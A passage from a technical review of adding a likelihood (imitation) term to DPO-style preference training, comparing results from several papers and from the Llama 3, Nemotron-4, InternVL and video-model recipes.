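Enforcing the labels more strongly also has drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label noise, since the reference policy's preference is sometimes correct when the label is wrong. Their full version of HyPO, which adds a stronger reference policy and a required gap between the two responses, also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.8% to 70.3%, while plain DPO lowered it to 73.5%.

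### Preference accuracy when β changes

Yuan and colleagues report accuracy only at weights of 0 and 0.03, so their results don't show how it changes at 0.1 or 0.5. Measurements are more complete for β, the other setting that controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models on UltraFeedback with plain DPO at five values of β. The table shows their results for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

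| β | Pairs ordered correctly by margin (%) | Pairs ordered correctly by plain log-probability (%) | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.4 |

Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised accuracy by 11 points when measured by plain log-probability, but by only 3 points when measured by margin. The 11-point gain was far larger than the gain from the likelihood term in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. A small β lets the policy move far enough from the reference policy to reverse the order of pairs that the reference policy ranks incorrectly.

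Preference accuracy alone is a poor guide for tuning the mixing weight. In the last row, at β = 0.005, accuracy rose by another 10 points but the win rate fell by 4. At the same setting, the second model, Tulu 2, ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly by plain log-probability, its highest score, but produced degenerate text. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that a smaller β produced more extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, which may explain the loss of quality.

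These results also show that a fair comparison of DPO with and without the term has to tune β for both. A plain DPO baseline with β = 0.1 scored 2 points below one with β = 0.01, a gap as large as the gain that Yuan and colleagues report for the term.

### A hundred passes over 1% of the data

Cho and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, training a model on a few pairs until it had practically memorised them. They took 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on them for 100 epochs with α = 1 and β = 0.1. This takes as many updates as one pass over the full dataset, but they used a learning rate at least 50 times higher than in their benchmark runs.

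Under plain DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. With the likelihood term, the chosen response's probability approached 1 and the rejected response's approached 0. Once the probabilities are close to these values, the likelihood term accounts for nearly all further training, whether the code sums or averages it over tokens.

Cho and colleagues present this as over-optimisation and stress how far the policy moved from the reference. Its KL divergence was 347 with the likelihood term and 372 under plain DPO, so the term did not cause the drift and may have reduced it slightly. The divergence was 240 under DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference policy.

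The damage is visible in the answers to one question, which asked for the value of X when X² + 3 = 12. The model trained with plain DPO kept repeating the equation, and the model trained with the likelihood term wrote a meaningless chain of fractions. One prompt is weak evidence, but it shows that a high probability for the training responses doesn't guarantee sensible answers to other prompts.

### Instruction following and maths with Qwen2.5

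In their benchmark runs, Cho and colleagues trained for up to three epochs on the full dataset at ordinary learning rates. They evaluated the models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For GSM8K, they instead trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. The KL column in the table comes from the separate 100-epoch runs, and the last row is their own method, Bounded DPO.

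| Training | KL after 100 epochs, 0.5B | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | – | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 372 | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, α = 1 | 347 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 177 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Adding the likelihood term raised the IFEval score by 0.7 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one. The score averages four accuracies, one of which is the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction under strict checking. On that measure, the small model gained six prompts and the large one seven. The standard error on this measure is about 2 points, or roughly ten prompts.

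Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and report the best combination of learning rate and number of epochs for each method. The scores therefore include some luck from selecting the best run, as well as run-to-run noise. The small gain appears at both model sizes, which makes it slightly more credible, but a second seed could reverse it.

On GSM8K, the likelihood term lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems. The drop is too small to be evidence of harm, but it contrasts with the large gain in the Llama 2 experiments. Two differences could explain the contrast. UltraInteract is a fixed public dataset, so the Qwen model did not write the solutions it imitated. Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on the chosen responses before preference training, so the likelihood term repeated training the model had already received. On IFEval, that fine-tuning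 had raised the small model's score by 6 points, compared with 2 for DPO and less than 1 for the likelihood term.

### Bounding the rejected response

Bounded DPO limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected response becomes less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference policy's:

$$L_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\lambda\,\pi(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

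With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Cho and colleagues, the second logarithm cannot fall below log 0.5, or −0.69. At β = 0.1, lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. In the invented pair, the chosen log-probability fell by 4 and the rejected log-probability by 12. The margin is then about −0.33, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.87, whereas plain DPO's loss falls.

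For a dataset with a single preference pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss decreases at every step. With λ = 0.5, that probability can fall by at most half. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the bound isn't guaranteed for every chosen response in a real dataset.

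Bounded DPO scored highest on both benchmarks and stayed closest to the reference policy in the 100-epoch run. On IFEval, it outscored DPO with the likelihood term by 1.2 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, again in single runs. On GSM8K, it led by 3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference.

It does not stop training from lowering the probability of a better response that nobody labelled. For a single pair, the loss is lowest only when the chosen response has probability 1, as with the likelihood term.

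### Methods without a reference policy

Many preference losses without a reference policy rely on a likelihood term in its place, as RRHF and SLiC-HF do. The three best-known newer methods differ in whether they include the term and how they score a response:

- CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) applies DPO's loss to the plain log-probabilities and adds the likelihood term.
- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the response's average probability per token. It also adds the likelihood term.
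- SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares average log-probabilities per token and asks for a fixed gap between them. It has no likelihood term.

SimPO's results show that a method can work without a reference policy or a likelihood term. The paper compares several methods on two model families. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent and includes SLiC-HF, an older ranking loss with a likelihood term.

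| Method | Likelihood term | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 11.6 | 32.4 | 19.8 | 36.7 |
| CPO | Yes | 13.1 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| DPO | No | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | No | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |

The two methods with a likelihood term scored lowest in every column. The comparison doesn't isolate the term, because SimPO also differs from CPO in its length normalisation and fixed gap. On the instruct version of Mistral, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (39.9% against 31.4%), but the advantage disappeared once AlpacaEval corrected for length.

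The source of the responses may explain part of CPO's deficit. For the instruct models, Yuan and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback from SimPO's developers, in which the model being trained wrote both responses. On Mistral, CPO trailed DPO by 9.5 points with other models' responses and by 0.2 with the model's own. On Llama 3, the gap grew from 2.0 to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 10.8 to 1.5 on Arena-Hard. This pattern would make sense if imitating other models' responses hurts performance more than imitating the model's own, although the instruct models also started from much stronger checkpoints.

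### Removing the term from ORPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the likelihood term more directly by training ORPO with and without it. They also tested ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), a similar method that raises the odds of the chosen response and lowers those of the rejected one without comparing the two. Both methods normally start from a base model and combine imitation and preference learning in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback first, then trained that checkpoint with the preference losses.

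| Method | Starting model | Likelihood term | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | Base | – | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO | Base | Yes | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO | Fine-tuned | Yes | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO | Fine-tuned | No | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT | Base | Yes | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | Fine-tuned | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | Fine-tuned | No | 16.4 | 10.6 |
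| DPO | Fine-tuned | No | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Starting from the same fine-tuned model, ORPO scored 13.4% with the likelihood term and 24.1% without it. The standard deviations are below 1 point, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each version, so benchmark noise or a poor learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap. The term also lowered ASFT's score by 5 points. A separate fine-tuning stage helped, but continuing to imitate the same responses during preference training did not.

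This result looks very different from the small gain in Yuan and colleagues' sweep, and the strength of the likelihood term can account for much of the difference. ORPO's formula puts its adjustable weight λ on the preference loss, not on the likelihood term, so the mixing weight in the sense used here is 1/λ. If both responses start with a typical token probability of 25%, the value implied by Yuan and colleagues' loss, ORPO's preference loss pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with strength 0.5/(1 − 0.25), or 0.67. At λ = 1, the likelihood term pushes with strength 1, so it starts 1.5 times as strong as the preference loss. In the Llama 3 sweep, a likelihood term with a weight of 0.03 started at only 3% of DPO's strength.

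Gorbatovski and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the one-stage versions, which corresponds to mixing weights of 10, 5, 2 and 1. The smallest mixing weight did best, and an even smaller one might have done better. They did not test small weights from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so we don't know how a term at 3% or 10% of the preference loss would have affected ORPO.

They also argue that the explicit term is redundant, because ORPO's preference loss can be rewritten as −log p for the chosen response plus other terms, so it already raises that response's probability. Unlike the explicit term, the preference loss weakens as the gap between the two responses' probabilities grows, so the model doesn't keep imitating a response after learning the preference.

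### How much the choice of loss matters after tuning

After removing the likelihood term, Gorbatovski and colleagues added a parameter β to ORPO and ASFT that scales the log-odds, as β scales the log-ratios in DPO. Tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned in a separate stage on UltraChat, a chat dataset, and compared eight methods from there, each with at least six values of β and four learning rates.

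On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 19.0%, IPO (a variant with a squared loss) 19.1%, ORPO 20.9% and SimPO 21.5%. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so these four are hard to tell apart. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that ORPO's reported advantage over DPO reversed once they tuned DPO's β. Many claims that one preference loss beats another may therefore reflect how well each group tuned its baselines.

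The other four methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues call them pointwise because they raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one independently. The first four are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on this model. There are 70 possible sets of four methods that could rank highest out of eight, so the pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. The gap between the groups was much less clear with a smaller model, and on an easier summarisation task nearly all methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

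According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, a pairwise loss pushes the two responses' scores in opposite directions with equal strength, so it gives no direct incentive to raise or lower both together. A pointwise loss also shifts the average score of a prompt's responses, which uses up some of the model's capacity without ranking them better. Adding a likelihood term to DPO makes its pairwise loss partly pointwise, because the term pushes on the chosen response with no matching push on the rejected one. This may be why a strong term hurts, but it remains a conjecture because they did not test DPO with the term.

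The fine-tuning stage that replaces the likelihood term can be short. In the same experiments, most methods trained on 5–10% of UltraChat (about 10,000 to 21,000 examples) reached at least 95% of the win rate they achieved with the full dataset, so most of the benefit of imitation on chat data seems to come early.

### Separating imitation by parameters

Preference training can undo the gains from a separate fine-tuning stage. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 36.3% to 44.3% by fine-tuning, but DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. Pang and colleagues saw a similar loss with Llama 2.

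Jian and colleagues' method, SPO, combines imitation with preference training but assigns the two tasks largely to different parameters. The model's original weights are trained on both losses, while small added matrices (LoRA adapters) are trained mainly on the preference loss. The imitation penalty is the current likelihood loss minus the lowest loss the original weights could reach with the adapters held fixed. SPO estimates that minimum with a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Because of the subtraction, the penalty doesn't push the adapters to reduce likelihood loss that the original weights could reduce alone.

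SPO reached 49.3% on GSM8K, 5 points above fine-tuning alone, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 50.5% to 54.4%. SPO also includes a penalty on the relative sizes of the two responses' gradients, so these results don't show how much the imitation term contributed.

In a smaller experiment, Jian and colleagues show that training can shift probability harmfully elsewhere even when chosen responses become more likely. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. It also made the omitted answer more likely, a change that can't be seen by tracking only the chosen and rejected log-probabilities.

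## Llama 3, Nemotron-4, InternVL and video models: the term in working recipes

In controlled tests on chat data, the likelihood term brought small gains at best, but the developers of several large models have trained with it. Meta used it to make training steadier, and NVIDIA used it to keep the policy close to the preference data. Meta disclosed the weight it used for Llama 3, and NVIDIA gave a search range for the weight in Nemotron-4's DPO stage, but neither published a comparison of runs with and without the term. The developers of the InternVL vision-language models and of Reg-DPO, a method for video models, did publish such comparisons, and in both, adding the term to plain DPO improved results a lot.

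### Llama 3: keeping the format intact

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained models of up to 405 billion parameters. After pre-training, the models went through six rounds of SFT followed by DPO. For DPO, Meta's team set β to 0.1 and, following Pang and colleagues' iterative recipe, added the likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.2. The aim was to make training more stable by preserving the format of the model's answers and stopping the chosen responses from losing probability.

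Meta's team did not specify whether they divided the term by response length. Pang and colleagues divided it, and if Meta's team did too, the term was weak. Responses in Meta's preference data average 284 tokens, so the term would start at 1.4% of DPO's strength and overtake DPO only at a margin of about 5. Without the division, it would start at four times DPO's strength and be the main training signal. The effect of reusing the 0.2 weight therefore depends on whether the term is divided by length.

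Meta also masked the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends, so that they don't count towards the DPO loss for either response. Models trained with these tokens in the loss sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's team suspected this was because both responses contain the tokens, so DPO trains the model to make the same token more likely in one response and less likely in the other.

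DPO trains the model to produce the token that ends a message after the chosen response and not after the rejected one, even if the rejected response ended in a sensible place. If the model learns the latter too strongly, it will keep writing when it should stop. Once the token is masked, DPO no longer trains the model directly on when to stop. The likelihood term could provide that training if it still covers the masked tokens. This would fit Meta's stated aim of preserving the format, but the team did not state it explicitly.

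The data look suitable for imitation. Annotators compared responses from two models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta's team kept only pairs where the chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better", and annotators edited some chosen responses to improve them. The DPO stage mostly used the newest batches, which came from the best models of earlier rounds, so the responses were fairly close to what the current policy would write.

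The evidence for both changes is thin. Meta's account of the DPO stage doesn't compare scores with and without either change. The team presents the link between formatting tokens and repetition as an observation and a hypothesis, and supports the likelihood term by citing Pang and colleagues and the DPO-Positive paper.

### Nemotron-4: a small weight and a filter

Besides the falling likelihoods, NVIDIA's team found that the policy overfitted when they trained it with plain DPO for long enough, and that an improvement on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a decline on another, such as the knowledge test MMLU. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, they added the likelihood term to keep the policy from moving far from the preference data. They considered this especially important because their responses came from a mix of intermediate models rather than the reference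 policy.

For Nemotron-4, Nvidia searched for the term's weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. These weights are far smaller than Meta's 0.2, but Nvidia's β was also very small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. The report doesn't give the final values of either. If the code sums the term over tokens, its initial strength could be anywhere from 0.7% of DPO's to nearly seven times DPO's. If the code averages over responses of 200 tokens, the maximum is about 3% of DPO's.

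NVIDIA's team also recognised that the term would teach the model to write like its chosen responses, including the bad ones. Where a prompt had no checkable answer, they used a reward model to select examples whose chosen response was good in absolute terms, not just better than the rejected one, which left 160,000 examples. For the later reward-aware stage, they relaxed the filter to get 300,000 examples and set the term's weight to 0.00001, the bottom of the earlier range. A smaller weight makes sense when the targets are less reliable, though the team does not give this as its reason.

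The published scores compare stages of training, and every preference stage included the likelihood term. During the DPO stage, MMLU went from 78.3 to 78.4, GSM8K from 87.9 to 88.5 and MT-Bench from 7.99 to 7.90. The team wanted the term to prevent large declines, and none occurred. But without a plain DPO run from the same checkpoint, we can't tell whether the term, the filter or the low learning rate was responsible.

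### InternVL: three losses on step-by-step answers

InternVL is a family of open models that answer questions about images. In 2024 its developers had an odd problem: asking the eight-billion-parameter InternVL2 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual maths, from 58.3% to 56.8%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, blamed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to continue correct text but not text that it wrote itself. They turned to preference training and found that plain DPO on a large dataset could produce repetitive answers and poor reasoning. Their remedy, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), combines three losses:

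$$L_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{BCO}} - \frac{1}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The last part is the likelihood term, divided by the response's length |y_c|, with a weight of 1. The middle part, BCO, judges each response separately. With ρ for β times a response's log-ratio to the reference policy, it is

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\log\sigma(\rho_c - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - \rho_r)$$

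BCO trains the policy so that the chosen response's ρ lies above a threshold δ and the rejected one's lies below it. The threshold is a moving average of earlier values of ρ. BCO therefore raises the chosen response's probability, as the likelihood term does, but this effect fades once the response's ρ is well above δ.

Despite its weight of 1, the likelihood term starts at only 7–9% of the combined push from the other two losses, close to its share in Pang and colleagues' maths recipe. This is because Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and their chosen responses average 300 tokens where an answer can be checked and 211 where it can't.

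#### Where the pairs came from

InternVL models generated both responses in every pair. For 2.5 million pairs, a program compared each solution's final answer with a known one, and the chosen response was a solution whose answer matched. This is essentially Pang and colleagues' procedure with images.

Another 750,000 pairs had no answer key. In these, the chosen response is a sample from the model. To make the rejected one, Wang and colleagues kept the first half of that sample and had the model complete it without the image, which leads to more invented details. The two responses share their first half word for word, so only the likelihood term trains that half directly. The term works roughly like the extra KL penalty from the section on Regularized Preference Optimization, keeping the policy near the model that generated the samples. Imitating the chosen responses doesn't improve the model's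 writing, because nobody selected them for quality.

#### With and without the term

To compare losses, Wang and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model on pairs from M3CoT, a set of science, maths and common-sense questions with images. They tested it on held-out questions from the same set, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

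| Preference loss | Step by step, without the term | Step by step, with the term | Direct, without the term | Direct, with the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 72.7 | 78.9 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Robust DPO | 74.2 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| AOT | 76.0 | 78.0 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| BCO | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| cDPO | 76.8 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 71.6 |

Robust DPO and cDPO allow for mislabelled pairs, and AOT compares the distribution of rewards across many pairs instead of one pair at a time. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 57.0% before training and 68.5% after SFT on the chosen responses.

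Wang and colleagues conclude that all these losses improve step-by-step reasoning when the term is added. They measure this as step-by-step accuracy minus direct accuracy, which did increase for all of them. But step-by-step accuracy itself stayed the same for BCO and fell by 2.6 points for cDPO, where the gap widened only because direct accuracy fell further.

The gain for plain DPO is 6.2 points. The standard error of such a difference would be about 1.9 points on a test of 1,000 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The chosen responses were all step-by-step solutions, which may be why direct answers hardly benefited.

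The most informative result comes from combining losses. Adding BCO to DPO, with no likelihood term, raised step-by-step accuracy from 72.7% to 78.5%. Adding the likelihood term as well, which gives the full MPO loss, raised it to 79.1%. BCO therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain over DPO alone, and the last 0.6 points are well within the noise. The likelihood term mattered far more when the other losses worked badly together, raising the accuracy of DPO combined with cDPO from 67.1% to 78.4%.

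All the losses ran at the same learning rate, with other settings taken from their original papers, so the rate may have been too high for plain DPO. Wang and colleagues report no run of DPO without the likelihood term on the full dataset, but their results there show that imitation explains a large part of the improvement. On MathVista, step-by-step accuracy rose from 56.8% to 64.2% with SFT on the chosen responses and to 67.0% with MPO. On M3CoT, it rose from 57.0% to 67.8% with SFT and to 79.2% with MPO.

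#### Who kept the recipe

*InternVL3* (2025) describes the same two stages, SFT and then MPO, with all three losses. Its developers use the likelihood term to teach the model how to produce preferred responses. Other teams building vision-language models adopted the whole recipe. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) used it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, again dividing the likelihood term by length and taking part of the preference signal from a reward model.

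The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) applied MPO to about 580,000 examples to improve Keye-VL on tasks other than reasoning. For 50,000 of these, it took datasets with known correct responses and used open models such as Qwen2.5-VL 72B to write the rejected ones. Unlike in the original experiments, the chosen responses were therefore not always the model's own samples. *RiverONE* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for calibration tasks, still used the recipe in June 2026. It gave another reason for the likelihood term, which was to prevent reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal) and keep the text fluent.

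### Video: imitation as a squared error

Video diffusion models have no tokens to sum over. They turn random noise into a video over many steps. To train one, developers mix a known amount of noise into an existing video, and the network predicts that noise or, in newer versions, the direction from the noise to the video. The exact probability of a video is impractical to compute, so developers use the squared prediction error in place of the negative log-probability. This substitute is natural because the log-probability of a value under a bell curve centred on the prediction is minus the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant.

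Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, used this substitute for both parts of the loss. Write E for the current model's squared error on a noised video and E′ for the reference model's:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) + r\,E_c, \qquad m = \beta\big[(E'_c - E_c) - (E'_r - E_r)\big]$$

The margin m grows when the model's error, relative to the reference model's, falls more on the chosen video than on the rejected one. The likelihood term is r times the error on the chosen video. As in a language model, DPO lowers the chosen video's error and raises the rejected one's with strength βσ(−m). The likelihood term adds r to the strength on the chosen video.

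Du and colleagues call βσ(−m) the DPO gradient ratio (DGR), and by default they set the likelihood term's weight r equal to it at every step. The chosen video's gradient then always has exactly twice the weight of the rejected video's, whereas a fixed r would let the likelihood term dominate as DPO's gradient shrinks.

#### Real videos as chosen responses

Their chosen videos are real footage, and the rejected ones are generated by a model from the same first frame and description, or from the description alone. These pairs need no human labelling. When the team instead paid annotators to score generated videos, 9,788 pairs took about ten days, and only 10.9% of them had both a good chosen video and a clear difference in quality. Real footage is off-policy but better than anything the model could generate, so there is little risk that the model learns to imitate videos worse than its own.

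#### How much weight is enough

Du and colleagues trained Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that animates a still image, on 12,000 pairs. They tested five fixed values of r, from 25 to 500, and four multiples of the DGR, from 0.2 to 2. Under plain DPO, the prediction errors on chosen and rejected videos both rose sharply, which is the video version of likelihood displacement, and the output became blurred in a grid-like pattern. More weight on the term made training steadier. From about r = DGR upwards, quality improved gradually and the error on real videos fell below the reference model's.

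Increasing the weight beyond that point changed the results little. Du and colleagues chose r = DGR because they worried that a larger weight might interfere with preference learning. Still, they report no collapse at r = 500, about four times DPO's initial push. By contrast, ORPO's likelihood term, at 1.5 times the strength of its preference loss, nearly halved the chat win rate. The quality of the chosen examples could plausibly explain the difference, though the models and losses differ too.

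The reported weights also allow an estimate of how much the term slows preference learning. In the default run, the DGR fell from about 125 to 90. The DGR starts at half of β, so β was around 250, and a DGR of 90 corresponds to a margin of about 0.6. Under the model's loss, that margin means a 64% chance that the real video is preferred. With r at twice the DGR, the margin reached only about 0.3. Du and colleagues credit the term with keeping the gradients from vanishing. It does so partly because the model learns the preference more slowly.

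With r at a fifth of the DGR, the weight fell from about 25 to zero. This shows a weakness in making the weight proportional to DPO's training signal. The term was meant to keep training the chosen video after that signal faded, but the weight fades with it. The default setting works because the term is strong enough from the start to prevent this.

#### Results

Human raters compared videos from Reg-DPO with videos from plain DPO and from SFT on the real footage. The table shows the counts of their verdicts on overall video quality for image-to-video generation.

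| Test set | Compared with | Reg-DPO better | Same | Reg-DPO worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human activity | DPO | 262 | 104 | 129 |
| Human activity | SFT | 258 | 95 | 142 |
| Mixed subjects | DPO | 169 | 232 | 99 |
| Mixed subjects | SFT | 203 | 173 | 124 |

When ties are excluded, raters preferred Reg-DPO to plain DPO 67% of the time on the first test set and 63% on the second. These margins are too wide to be due to the choice of prompts. Reg-DPO also beat plain DPO when the model worked from text alone.

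SFT on real footage made the model generate nearly static videos, and the automatic score for movement on the human-activity set fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Plain DPO raised the score to 0.57, and Reg-DPO scored 0.54. The likelihood term therefore removed some of the movement that DPO had added, while other measures such as image quality improved.

The trade-off was less favourable in speech synthesis. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026), which covers models that produce sounds such as laughter and sighs along with words, reports that adding SFT to DPO made training much more stable but weakened DPO's effect. On prompts with a single such sound, DPO lowered the character error rate from 2.74% to 2.36%, but with SFT added the rate was 2.78%, slightly worse than before training. On a related measure, PCER, the combination kept nearly all of DPO's gain (32.8 before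 training, 25.8 with DPO and 26.0 with both). Both responses in each preference pair were synthetic, whereas Du and colleagues had real footage to imitate.

### What the training libraries offer

Many people run DPO with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library, where the default loss is plain DPO with β = 0.1. The 2026 version of the library's *DPO Trainer* documentation explains how to add the likelihood term. The user lists several losses, such as "sigmoid" for DPO and "sft" for the likelihood term, and gives each a weight. The worked example is MPO, with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0.

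If a user lists the losses without setting weights, each gets a weight of 1.0. Hugging Face describes the "sft" option only as the negative log-likelihood loss, without saying how it averages over tokens, which is worth checking in the installed version's code before copying a weight from a paper. Combining losses also rules out Liger Kernel, an add-on that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%, because it supports only one loss at a time.

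TRL records the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, so users can check whether they need the likelihood term before adding it. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is a fifth of the one in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so users who keep the default may never see the repetitive answers that led to MPO.

TRL also includes two losses from a method called APO. One raises the likelihood of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and Hugging Face suggests it for a model that is worse than its chosen responses. The other lowers both, the rejected ones more strongly, and is meant for a model that is already better than the chosen responses. The likelihood term suits only the first kind of model.

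Swift, another training library, has a setting called rpo_alpha that mixes SFT loss into DPO. Its documentation describes the purpose as training stability and separately recommends SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. Doing both trains the model to imitate the same responses twice, which brought no clear benefit in Cho and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5.

Some open recipes from 2025 omit the term. RLHFlow's iterative DPO for maths scored slightly higher without it. The Olmo recipe also leaves it out. Its chosen responses come from a model no better than the one being trained, so imitating them does harm.

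## Weak chosen responses: imitation lowers a stronger model's performance

Public preference datasets often contain responses from older models, so a newer model may already write better answers than the chosen ones. Training it to imitate those answers can lower its performance considerably, while DPO on the same pairs can still improve it. The clearest experiments compare pure imitation with pure DPO. They show the direction of a likelihood term's effect on such data, but we can only infer that combining the two losses does harm.

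### SFT and DPO on the same weak pairs

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100. These ratings come from people's votes between pairs of answers. The strongest model left in the data, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, below both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). The team trained each Llama model on the remaining pairs, once with DPO and once with SFT on the chosen responses. The averages in the table cover eight benchmarks.

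| Training | 3B average | 8B average | 8B, IFEval | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 24.9 | 81.6 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 8.9 | 80.8 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 64.5 | 81.1 | 26.3 | 80.4 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's average score by 7.8 points and the 3B model's by 3.8, which is consistent with the damage growing with the distance between a model and its targets. More than half of the 8B model's loss came from IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, while its coding score barely changed. DPO, using the same chosen responses, raised the averages, though by only 0.6 and 1.2 points.

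Geng and colleagues call this effect delta learning. They hypothesise that some preference pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even when SFT on that response would harm the model or not help it. The model learns from the delta, which is the difference in quality between the two responses.

In another experiment, the model wrote the chosen responses itself, so they were no better than what it could already produce. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most probable next token, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the loss under SFT is relevant to recipes that imitate a model's own samples. Such imitation helped in Pang and colleagues'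 maths experiments, where a program had first removed the solutions with wrong answers.

None of these runs mixes the two losses. A likelihood term usually acts at a fraction of DPO's strength, but the drop it causes can't be estimated by taking that fraction of 7.8 points. The SFT runs also used higher learning rates than the DPO runs and batches eight times as large. The closest evidence from a mixed loss is Gorbatovski and colleagues' ORPO experiment, in which removing a strong likelihood term nearly doubled the win rate. But they started from a base model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback itself, not from a chat model that was already better than the responses in the data.

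Anyone who runs the missing test should first convert the likelihood term's weight, α. Geng and colleagues divide each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the response's length and set β to 5 or 10. At the start of training, a length-averaged likelihood term with α = 1 would then have 40% of DPO's strength at β = 5 and 20% at β = 10, whatever the response's length. In Pang and colleagues' recipe, the same α gave about 10%.

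### Preferring three headings to two

Geng and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with an exact number of headings, checked the count, and trained the same model on the results. The test prompts asked for bold sections without giving a number.

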